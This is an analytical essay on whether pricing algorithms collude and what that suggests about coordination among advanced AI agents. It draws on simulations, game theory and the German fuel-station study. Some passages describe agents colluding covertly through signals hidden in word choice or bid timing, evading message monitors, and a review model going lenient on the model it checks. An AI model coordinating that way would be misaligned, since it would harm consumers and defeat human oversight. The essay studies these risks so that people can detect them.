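# What coordination between pricing algorithms tells us about risk from advanced AI agents

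## What counts as acting together, and what makes a warning sign informative?

Pricing algorithms are programs that set or recommend prices from data, some by fixed rules and some by learning from the results of earlier prices. Airlines, hotels and online shops use them widely, and related programs bid for advertising space. Researchers, regulators or plaintiffs have linked such software to coordinated outcomes in German fuel retail, US rental housing and online ad auctions. Firms have also begun to hand work to language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. These agents can also write to one another.

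Together, the two developments raise the question of whether more capable agents are likely to coordinate unnoticed, as simple pricing software may already have done. A capable program can presumably find whatever a simple one finds by accident, but this supports a yes only if the simple programs really coordinated, rather than merely charging similar prices, and if no human arranged it. Coordination here means that several agents adjust their behaviour to one another and reach a joint result they would not reach by acting independently. Several other things look the same from outside.

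### One price, four explanations

Suppose Ana and Ben run two online shops that sell the same kettle. Each kettle costs either shop $20 to buy and ship. Twenty customers a day will buy the kettle at any price up to $30, and they buy from the cheaper shop, splitting evenly if the prices match. Both shops price in whole dollars. If Ana and Ben each think only of that day's profit, they will undercut each other until the price reaches $22. They will stop there because a shop that cut its price to $21 would sell twice as many kettles at half the profit on each, and so earn no more.

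That $22 is the competitive benchmark, which is the price (or more generally the behaviour) to expect if each party acted independently. A seller's margin is the price minus its cost per unit, so at the benchmark each shop has a margin of $2 and makes $20 a day. Now an outsider visits the two websites and finds both kettles priced at $30.

Perhaps Ana phoned Ben and they agreed on it. This is explicit collusion, coordination by an agreement the parties have communicated to each other, and it brings each shop $100 a day. It is still explicit collusion if software carries out the agreement. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes a US case in which people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to keep to them.

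Ana and Ben could also keep the price high without ever speaking. Ana knows that a cut to $29 would bring in all twenty customers and $180 for one day, but that Ben would notice by evening and respond. If the price then fell back to $22, the cut would have earned an extra $80 once and lost $80 every day after that. Ben can do the same sum, so both leave the price where it is. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which firms sustain high prices (or low bids in an auction) by reacting to each other, without an agreement. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) associates it with transparent markets that have few sellers, and notes that any lasting collusion needs a common policy, a way to monitor it and a way to punish departures. In the kettle market, the public price list allows monitoring and the threat of a price war serves as punishment.

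Both shops might also subscribe to the same pricing service, whose program recommends $30 to each. When competitors coordinate through a common third party, such as a software vendor or a bidding agency, this is called hub-and-spoke coordination. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) separates three routes to harm when the hub is a pricing-software company: the vendor and its clients may have agreed to fix prices, they may have agreed to exchange information in a way that weakens competition, or the vendor may cause the harm alone, without its clients' request or knowledge.

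Two firms can use the same pricing vendor without coordinating. If the program works out the best price for Ana given what Ben charges, and separately does the same for Ben, it does what two separate consultants might have done. The OECD accepts that a common tool which optimises for each user independently does not necessarily restrict competition. Whether there is coordination depends on how far the program aligns its users, either through its code (a common method or purpose) or through its data (a pool of information drawn from rivals). The fact that both shops signed up is also weak evidence of coordination because, as Harrington points out, better pricing can be profitable for a firm whether or not its competitors subscribe.

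The remaining explanation is that the factory raised its price, so a kettle now costs either shop $28, and the shops did not coordinate. They stop undercutting each other at $30 for the same reason they used to stop at $22, and each still makes $2 a kettle. Both prices rose on the same morning because both owners opened the same email from the factory. The shops behaved similarly because they received similar inputs. Software widens the range of inputs that rivals can share, since two programs may use the same demand forecast or weather feed.

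The shops' reactions don't show whether they are acting together either, because if Ben cuts the price, Ana will probably follow in all of these stories. In the competitive one, a shop that didn't follow would sell nothing.

### Why economists have to infer coordination from prices

The four explanations differ in how each seller's choice depends on the other's, which the price alone does not show. An economist who could read the invoices could at least tell whether the last one is true, because the invoices would show whether the margin is $10 or $2. However, firms rarely publish their costs, and even a full set of invoices would not reveal the benchmark. The economist has to estimate it, because it describes a market that did not exist, with the same customers and costs but with sellers acting independently.

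Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* says this work takes a lot of data and time, because the analyst must control for the many other things that move prices. The analyst can estimate a competitive benchmark and compare the suspects' behaviour with it, or fit a collusive model and a competitive model to the same data and see which fits better. Both methods depend on an accurate model of competition. An analyst who underestimates the kettle shops' costs by $5 will overestimate their margin by $5, and could mistake the difference for a sign of collusion.

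A real gap between price and benchmark does not show what caused it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the obstacles to studying pricing software. Outsiders usually cannot see which firms have adopted it. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect prices anyway. And if the software did raise margins, it may have done so through better price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who are willing to pay more. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) adds that, in economic theory, programs that instantly match price cuts can raise prices across a market even without collusion.

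Algorithms do offer investigators one advantage. As Clark and Ershov note, a program's pricing rules are written in its code, whereas human colluders keep theirs in their heads. This helps only investigators who have access to the code, and it helps less if the program learns, because the code then specifies how it learns, while its eventual strategy depends on the data.

Court rulings are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Economists treat collusion as a market outcome, while competition law, as the OECD explained in *Algorithms and Collusion*, focuses on how firms reach that outcome. It generally forbids only anti-competitive agreements, so it mostly doesn't cover tacit collusion. When there is no direct evidence of an agreement, courts in some countries look for "plus factors", which are signs beyond parallel pricing that the firms did not act independently, such as messages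 that reveal an intention to collude. A defendant can therefore win in court even if prices were coordinated, and a settlement doesn't prove that they were.

### Coordination that nobody is watching

The meaning of "unnoticed" in the opening question depends on who fails to notice. The operator is the person or firm that an algorithm or agent acts for (much of the research literature says "principal"). Unmonitored coordination is coordination among agents that no responsible human has authorised and none is observing as it happens.

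If Ana and Ben agree on $30 and load that price into their programs, the coordination is monitored even if customers and regulators know nothing of it, because both operators authorised it. The case is less obvious when a vendor's engineers secretly write a program to maximise its clients' joint profit, since the engineers know about the coordination but the operators don't. Coordination becomes unmonitored when two programs, each instructed only to earn as much as possible, settle at $30 while Ana and Ben see only better monthly figures. High prices under shared software are therefore not enough to show that machines coordinated without anyone's knowledge.

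Those better monthly figures can keep collusion from being noticed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that most failures of AI agents hurt the organisation that deploys them, while collusion typically benefits it at consumers' expense. The people best placed to notice collusion therefore have the least reason to look for it. Agents can also coordinate without detectable communication, which defeats any monitoring that relies on reading their messages. Reid and colleagues add a covert variant, in which agents hide signals in their choice of words or in the size and timing of their bids. By the definition above, this is explicit collusion whenever the signals carry an agreement, but an observer who misses them would mistake it for tacit collusion.

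### Why AI risk researchers care

Kettles priced at $30 do modest harm, but the case matters for AI safety because two parties were supposed to keep each other in check and a third party relied on them to do so.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars trying to avoid a crash follow incompatible rules about which side to yield on. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have left them better off, as when they exhaust a shared fishery. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, and markets are the standard example.

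Several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe also depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. They use one system to check another, for example by having one model review a second model's work and report the faults to a human. If the two models become lenient with each other, the human is in the position of a customer whose sellers coordinate their prices, but has no price to look at. The benchmark would have to be something like the rate at which the reviewer reports faults when it gains nothing by keeping quiet, and someone would have to measure that rate in advance.

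Hammond and colleagues also suggest that collusion and conflict may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because in both cases the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want. They expect miscoordination, by contrast, to ease as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. This argument from incentives gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength, so evidence from real markets would be very useful.

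Capable agents also make the four-way distinction harder to apply. Hammond and colleagues point out that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and many agents run on the same underlying model. Suppose Ana and Ben both deploy copies of one model, and both copies choose $30 on the first day, before either has seen the other's price. If each copy would have chosen $30 whatever it expected the other to do, this is similar behaviour from similar inputs. But a copy might also choose $30 because it reasons that the other copy will make the same choice, so a high price is safe. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. It fits the definition of coordination, although it needs neither messages nor a history of punishment. The outsider with two browser tabs open could not tell which of the two had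 happened.

Agents can also cause harm without coordinating. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all respond to the same small price cut by switching supplier at once, which pushes up the new supplier's price and makes them all switch again. Each agent acts independently, but their combined switching destabilises the market. This would need a different remedy from coordination, because the agents are responding to the same signal and have no understanding between them to break up.

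### Early signs and informative signs

A good warning sign of unmonitored coordination should appear early, and it should also distinguish coordination from anything that resembles it.

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the harm it should warn of. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable that observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a smoke alarm next to the cooker sounds in 95 of 100 kitchen fires, but also on 19 of 100 evenings without a fire, because someone is frying onions. Its likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 19, or 5, meaning the alarm is five times as likely to sound on an evening with a fire as on one without. If the alarm were in the hall, it might sound in 90 of 100 fires but on only one in 100 evenings without a fire, for a ratio of 90. It would be far more informative there, but it would sound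 later because the smoke has to reach the hall. Evidence that appears only after the harm is done, such as a burnt-out kitchen, can have a very high likelihood ratio but is useless as a warning.

How worried the household should be when the alarm sounds depends on both the ratio and how common fires are, and the same holds for coordination among agents. But the ratio alone is enough to separate some weak evidence from strong. Two kettles at the same price are about equally probable under all four explanations, so the match has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's opinion. It seems like stronger evidence only if collusion is compared with two shops picking prices at random, which is the wrong alternative. A margin of $10 where the benchmark is $2 is much stronger evidence against the shared-costs explanation. However, it is little help in determining whether Ana and Ben talked,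 and customers have been paying it for months by the time anyone has measured it.

Competition authorities meet this difficulty when they run statistical screens over bids for public contracts. *Collusion in Public Procurement*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes such screens as often suggestive but not conclusive, because competition could also explain the bidding patterns they flag. One question Harrington (2015) asks of market data in *Behavioral Screening* is whether a collusive model fits better than a competitive one, which is close to asking for a likelihood ratio.

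With AI agents, the ratio can also change once people start to rely on it. Open talk of price-fixing between two agents is strong evidence of collusion today, and Reid and colleagues rate this form of collusion as the easiest to detect by monitoring messages. They warn developers against training agents to avoid triggering that monitor, because the training would favour tacit and covert collusion. The monitor would then raise no alerts whether or not the agents were coordinating, so a lack of alerts would no longer be evidence either way.

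## How can separate pricing programs reach high prices without an agreement?

Ana and Ben could keep their kettle prices at $30 without speaking because each expected a price cut to start a price war. That expectation deters a cut only if they value later profits enough. Economists study this with a repeated game, in which the same firms set prices again and again and can react to what happened before.

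### When undercutting doesn't pay

In a simple example, two firms set prices once a week. Each earns $5,000 a week while both keep the price high. A firm that undercuts earns $9,000 in the week of the cut, because it takes most of its rival's customers. The next week the rival cuts its price too, and from then on both earn $2,000 a week. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of a dollar received a week from now. If δ is 0.9, next week's dollar is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar two weeks away is worth 81 cents.

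In thousands of dollars, keeping the price high is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 9 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, or 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ). The high price holds if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 5 ≥ 9 − 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

Undercutting is less profitable the faster the rival reacts. If the rival needs four weeks to notice the cut, the undercutter earns 9 a week for four weeks before its earnings fall to 2. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 4/7, so δ must be at least 0.87. If the rival's software responds within a day, the undercutter gets only a seventh of that first week's gain. A δ of 0.02 is then enough, so even a firm that cared almost nothing about next week would not cut its price.

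Real firms discount next week's money by a fraction of a percent, so almost any pair of sellers who can see each other's prices meets the condition. Many such pairs compete anyway, because the condition only shows that a high price can last once both firms expect it to. A low price can last too, since neither firm gains by raising its price alone. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021) describes the sceptics' view that, in practice, competitors need illegal communication to settle on a particular high price and a way of defending it. The next question is whether two programs could settle on both by trial and error.

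### How Q-learning works

Most of the research on this question uses Q-learning, a method from 1989 for learning which actions pay off in the long run. The program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, such as the two prices that the shops charged last period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge now. The number in a cell, called Q, is the program's current estimate of all the discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In every period the program does four things:

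1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random, which lets it discover alternatives.
3. It records the profit it made and the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used, by this rule:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new row)

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 80, the program earns 5, and the best cell in the new row holds 90. With δ at 0.95, the new experience gives a value of 5 + 0.95 × 90 = 90.5. With α at 0.15, the cell moves 15% of the way from 80 to 90.5, to about 81.6.

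The same rule can learn to bid in an auction. It contains no term for the rival's profit and no instruction to cooperate or retaliate. The rival's price matters only because it helps determine the program's own profit and the next row. But if a price cut tends to lead to rows where the rival also charges a low price, the low values in those rows gradually lower the program's estimate for cutting. A program can thus learn to avoid price cuts without representing why they go badly.

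### The simulations that started the debate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set two Q-learning programs against each other in a simulated market. The two firms had equal costs and sold similar but not identical products, so the cheaper one gained some of its rival's customers but not all of them. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit. Each remembered only the last pair of prices, so its Q-table had 225 rows, one for each possible pair, and 3,375 cells. The programs chose prices completely at random at first, then did so less often over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 periods.

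Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as a profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive benchmark and 100% at full monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%, falling to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. They also removed the conditions that tacit collusion requires. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only small gains. When they lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 points of that.

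Calvano and colleagues did not consider high prices alone enough to show that the programs were colluding, so they used a forced-deviation test. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period to whatever would earn it the most in that period, then let it return to its own strategy. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both programs gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut was unprofitable overall, and the typical loss was 3% to 4% of discounted profit. When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. The researchers argued that punishment would produce these further cuts, but a mechanical return to the old prices would not.

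Klein studied firms that take turns to set prices, which may be closer to how online sellers behave. Each program saw only its rival's current price and chose among seven prices. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a collusive equilibrium, meaning profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could do better given the other's strategy. In 241 of these, the price maximised joint profit. When one firm was forced to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices spiralled down, so the firm lost more than it gained from the cut, and the high price then returned.

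With 25 prices to choose from, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium. Prices instead cycled, with a long series of small undercuts followed by a sudden jump. The same program always made the costly jump, and the other benefited from it. Average profits still stayed above the benchmark, so prices remained high even without an equilibrium.

### High prices without threats

A regulator that requires pricing programs to be unable to threaten a price war may still not prevent high prices. *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, October 2025) explains why, based on a proof in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024).

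The argument relies on regret. A seller has regret if one fixed price would have earned more over all the rounds than the prices it actually charged. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the average regret shrinks towards zero. A no-swap-regret algorithm gives the stronger guarantee that the seller could not have gained even by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging $27 every time it charged $28. Earlier work had shown that two sellers who both use no-swap-regret algorithms end up at competitive prices, so these algorithms looked safe.

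Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens if only one seller uses such an algorithm. Suppose the product costs nothing to make, the cheaper seller wins each sale, and buyers will pay up to $1. The other seller ignores its competitor and picks a price at random between zero and $1 in every round. If the learning seller charges p dollars, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at 50 cents. A no-regret algorithm will therefore settle near 50 cents, although two sellers undercutting each other would end near zero. The learning seller then earns about 25 cents a round on average. The random seller wins when it draws a price below 50 cents, and averages about 12.5 cents a round.

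The random seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. In numerical tests, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that the random seller's best fixed mix of prices earns each seller about 37 cents, so buyers pay about 74% of the monopoly price. If the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to any other algorithm. The random seller never reacts to anything, so it cannot be threatening the learner, and neither seller is failing to optimise.

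Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist who helped establish the earlier result, told Quanta Magazine that collusion is "a two-way thing" and that a single seller must be able to refuse it. He would permit only no-swap-regret algorithms. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the proof, replied in effect that a seller can have regret just by pricing naively, which has never been illegal. This case is not tacit collusion as defined here, because only one firm reacts to the other.

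Programs can also reach high prices without threats through mistakes in learning. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the high prices in simulations either to programs that learn tit-for-tat or to statistical mistakes. Klein describes one such mistake, in which two similar programs end up testing the same prices at the same time. If Ana's program tries $28 only when Ben's does, neither collects data on what happens when only one shop is cheap. A program can also mistakenly leave its rival out of its estimate of demand. When both shops raise prices together, each loses few customers, so each program estimates that customers barely care about price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines errors of this type, partly in a model fitted to the US rental market.

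### Genuine or spurious collusion

Economists call collusion genuine when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high price. They call it spurious when the algorithms "merely fail to find the undercutting that would pay" (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where genuine collusion is impossible. The dispute is about whether their own 2020 result showed genuine collusion.

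Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave an early reason to doubt that pricing programs learn genuine collusion. They studied short-sighted programs that updated their estimates after each period even for prices they had not charged. Prices fell to the competitive level, which suggested that they had been high because the programs had never properly evaluated some of their options. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

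Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) present the most thorough challenge so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, switched learning off, and repeated the forced-deviation test. The original result held up, as a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it had after a price cut.

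A strict punishment rule might also react to any departure from the agreed price, so this alone is not conclusive. But in 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so high prices would have returned after any disturbance. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers instead, prices still returned in 70% of trials, though more slowly.

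They also replaced the rival with a scripted opponent that kept its price high until it was first undercut, then priced competitively forever. This is the opponent from the repeated game above, and a patient seller should not undercut it. Yet 77% of the trained programs undercut it within four periods and never regained the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each program's actual rival, allowing for plans that keep deviating for many periods. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the program was earning, but the programs had stopped exploring before finding it. Although the rival's response made the simplest deviation unprofitable, on this account high prices lasted because the programs never tried the right deviation.

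This seems to conflict with the 2020 paper, in which about half the sessions ended with each program playing a best response to the other, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check covered only single steps away from the usual prices, so it would miss a profitable plan that abandons those prices for good. Their explanation depends on their reading of the earlier method. Training also matters, since the average gain fell to 10.4% when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the larger experiment is strong evidence that the usual forced-deviation test cannot establish genuine collusion by itself. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still attributes the high prices to learned punishment, but it relies on the 2020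 findings, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Suppose Ben replaces his program with one that searches more thoroughly for profit. If the collusion was genuine, the new program will find no profitable price cut, and kettles will stay at $30. If it was spurious, the program will probably find one, and prices will fall at least until Ana's program adapts. More capable software would therefore tend to undo spurious collusion but not genuine collusion. It might not undo the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found, because both of their sellers were already optimising.

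A finer choice of prices should also weaken spurious collusion, because it leaves more options untested, but the simulations conflict. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices rose 64% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with 15 prices to choose from, but only 24% of the way with 100. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. These figures are not directly comparable, because Calvano and colleagues measured profits rather than prices, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the amount of training fixed.

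High prices hurt buyers whatever the explanation. In the 2026 replication, the average price was about 1.78, roughly a fifth above the competitive price of 1.47. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that the harm comes from the prices and not from the strategies behind them, so it uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level.

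### Long training, stable markets and similar programs

Critics also doubt that these simulations resemble real markets. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to matter to a firm, and that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm. The timescale problem is serious because, in a typical setting, the 2020 programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour.

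Calvano and colleagues answered that profits began to rise long before learning finished, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing programs that had learned with different partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with learning switched off, and their price measure fell from 67% to 13%. Little of the coordination carried over to a new partner, so a firm that trained its program alone would still lose some profit while the program relearned in the real market.

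Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used programs that can choose any price within a range and update their estimates for many similar prices at once. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing, which is still a long time for a market to stay unchanged. In 36% of simulations, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. This is the limited test that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso criticised, so the study is stronger evidence of faster learning than of genuine collusion.

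Frick kept costs and demand constant and allowed no firms to enter or leave. Calvano and colleagues had relaxed some of these assumptions in 2020. Random swings in demand lowered the profit gain only to between 70% and 80%. Random entry and exit lowered it to below 60%, fewer than a tenth of sessions ended in mutual best responses, and a forced price cut was often profitable. Later work has relaxed the assumption of a stable market less than any other.

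The general objection that programs must be similar to reach high prices looks weaker, because the two sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* reach them with entirely different methods. That result depends on demanding assumptions, including that total demand is fixed and that sellers can see the probabilities behind each other's prices. For Q-learning, similarity isn't sufficient, since programs of identical design failed to coordinate when they had learned with different partners. The objection about training time applies less to language-model agents, because they are already trained.

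## What happened at German filling stations when pricing software arrived?

The best-known field evidence on whether separate pricing programs raise prices comes from German petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, *Journal of Political Economy*, 2024) studied station margins after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. It found that margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only at those with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

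### A public record of every price

Germany has unusually good data because its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was worried about petrol prices long before pricing software arrived. In 2011 it concluded that five oil companies jointly dominated the regional markets. It found recurring pricing patterns but no illegal agreements, according to a 2018 government report to the German parliament. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a Market Transparency Unit, which passes the new prices on to websites, phone apps and satellite navigation systems. The December 2020 version of the study used these records for every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. A station's margin is its pump price minus the regional wholesale price.

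The reporting duty was supposed to help drivers find cheap fuel, but Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, point out that it also gives pricing programs data to learn from and a perfect view of rivals' prices. Tacit collusion depends on sellers monitoring each other's prices, so the German results may not apply to markets where sellers can hide them.

Vendors reveal little about their programs. Clark and Ershov gathered from promotional material that the software trains on past prices, sales and costs, then keeps adjusting as new results come in. Vendors also say that a large majority of customers let it run without human intervention. If so, coordination between these programs could easily go unmonitored. But marketing material is weak evidence of how much a program learns or how closely customers watch it.

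### Working out who had adopted

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it from behaviour. They tracked four markers at each station:

1. how many times a day it changed its price
2. how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
3. how strongly its prices responded to changes in the crude oil price
4. how strongly they responded to local weather

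For each marker, the researchers looked for a structural break, a date when a pattern changes abruptly. The test splits the data at each week in turn and scores how much better two separate patterns, one before the split and one after, fit the data than a single pattern does. The week with the highest score is the best candidate for a break. They classed a station as an adopter if its best candidates for at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other.

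Suppose a station changes its price five times a day until June 2017 and twelve times a day from then on. Two weeks later, it starts responding to rivals within minutes instead of hours. This station counts as an adopter of pricing software. A station that only started changing its price more often does not, because a new manager might have done that by hand. About 20% of stations were classed as adopters.

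Some week always has the highest score, even at a station where nothing changed, so two best candidates can fall close together by chance. The main reason to trust the method is that most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' materials suggest the software became widely available. Chance breaks would have been scattered across the whole period. Something real probably changed that summer, but the timing doesn't prove that the change was learning software. A brand that moved pricing from station managers to head office, using a simpler program, could have produced similar breaks.

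### What happened to margins

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead. For example, a station's new manager might buy the software and also stop giving discounts. The station's margin would then rise partly because the discounts ended. To avoid this problem, economists use an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely and affects the margin only through adoption.

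To estimate the software's effect, Assad and colleagues looked at what each station's brand did. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, as brands had done with electronic payment. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A single station's new manager has little influence on that share, so the method should exclude the manager's effect. Using the share as an instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

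Two comparisons suggest that the increase is related to competition. In the first, stations without a local competitor gained little or nothing from adopting the software. If it had raised margins by forecasting demand better, or by charging more when drivers are less careful about price, these stations should have gained too. In the January 2021 version, their highest prices even fell.

The second comparison covers markets with two or three stations. Margins rose by almost 40% where all the stations adopted pricing software, relative to markets where none did, but did not rise where only some adopted it. In the January 2021 version of the paper, which looked at two-station markets, the increase where both stations adopted was 3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

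This second result is harder to explain by good software alone, because a station with better pricing should benefit even if its neighbour still sets prices by hand. However, the result probably comes from a small number of markets. With 20% of stations adopting the software overall, both stations would have adopted it in only 4% of two-station markets if neighbours adopted independently. The true share may be higher, since adoption could cluster by region.

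Many readers know the study by the earlier figures in Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper, which reported that margins rose 9% for adopters with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. Hammond and colleagues use these figures in their report on multi-agent risks, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) still gives 28% although it cites the 2024 article.

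The estimates changed as the researchers revised their methods. Early versions used three markers of adoption, including the average size of price changes, and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. The final version replaced that marker with responses to oil prices and weather and classed about 20% as adopters, and the average effect rose from 9% to 15%. The estimate for two-station markets had risen earlier, from nearly 30% in a July 2020 draft, which put the average effect at 12%, to 38% by December 2020. The new markers cannot explain that rise, because the researchers were still using the old ones. The final figure of almost 40% also covers three-station markets. Throughout these revisions, the largest increases came where all the competitors had adopted, so that pattern is better established than the size of the effect.

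The brand instrument fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as telling its stations to stop fighting for market share. The first comparison is evidence against a general order to raise margins, which would also have affected stations without competitors, but it can't rule out an order to stop undercutting, because those stations had nobody to undercut. The researchers also tried replacing the brand instrument with the quality of local broadband, which the cloud-based software needs and a brand's commercial strategy probably doesn't influence. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

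Errors in identifying adopters can also inflate the 15%. Suppose a brand's support leads 40 more of its stations to adopt, but the break test detects only 30 of them. The method then divides the extra profit of 40 stations among 30, which overstates the effect on each by a third. If adoption had no effect on profit, this kind of error would not create the appearance of one.

### Did the programs learn to collude?

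Margins rose only where competitors all used software, which suggests that the software weakened competition. The cause could be tacit collusion, but programs that automatically match price cuts could have the same effect without any learning. Assad and colleagues therefore looked at how stations reacted to each other.

In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Its response to a rival's price increases did not change. In two-station markets, the more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one, according to the January 2021 version of the paper. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival immediately cuts its price too.

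The faster response to price cuts is partly a result of the method, because quick reactions to competitors are one of the four markers used to choose the stations. That marker covers both cuts and rises, so it doesn't explain why the stations responded differently to the two. But a simple rule such as "never be more expensive than the station across the road" would also produce this difference, and the idea was familiar in this market because Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee in 2015. Clark and Ershov compare the behaviour both to punishment strategies and to price matching. The decline in undercutting is more informative, but it also fits either explanation, since there is little point in undercutting a rival who always matches.

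The timing is better evidence of learning. In the January 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. A fixed matching rule should have affected margins almost immediately, while a program that learns from experience might need months.

The delay counts against an instant effect of matching, but it is only weak evidence that the programs learned to collude by themselves. Most of the adopters' breaks fell in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the researchers could observe the higher margins for only about half a year. The delay is also surprisingly short compared with the simulations they cite. Even at 18 price changes a day, the German average in early 2024, a station makes about 6,600 changes a year, while the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues typically needed 850,000 periods. Commercial software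 may learn much faster because it trains on historical data first, but that makes it harder to explain why margins took a year to move. People might have caused the delay, for example if managers gradually stopped overriding the software or vendors adjusted it after seeing the first results.

Nobody outside the industry knows whether competing stations used the same vendor, which leaves the mechanism unclear. If they did, the vendor could have coordinated their prices. If they used different vendors, the programs must have adjusted to each other through prices alone, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers most. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) lists this as an open question and rates the 2020 working paper as only weakly positive evidence. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of who uses which petrol-pricing software. They say they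 know of no direct evidence that any vendor or brand in the study behaved anticompetitively.

The study also measures the increase against markets without adopters, which may not have been competitive. The Bundeskartellamt had found a dominant group of five companies six years before the software spread. Human managers may already have been keeping prices above the competitive level, in which case the programs strengthened existing coordination or learned it from the historical prices they trained on. That would take less capability than discovering collusion from scratch, though drivers would be no better off.

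The study of German filling stations gives good evidence that competition softened where all the local stations changed how they set prices, and reasonable evidence that software was responsible. It does not distinguish learned collusion from automatic price matching or coordination through a vendor. Hammond and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies in order to collude.

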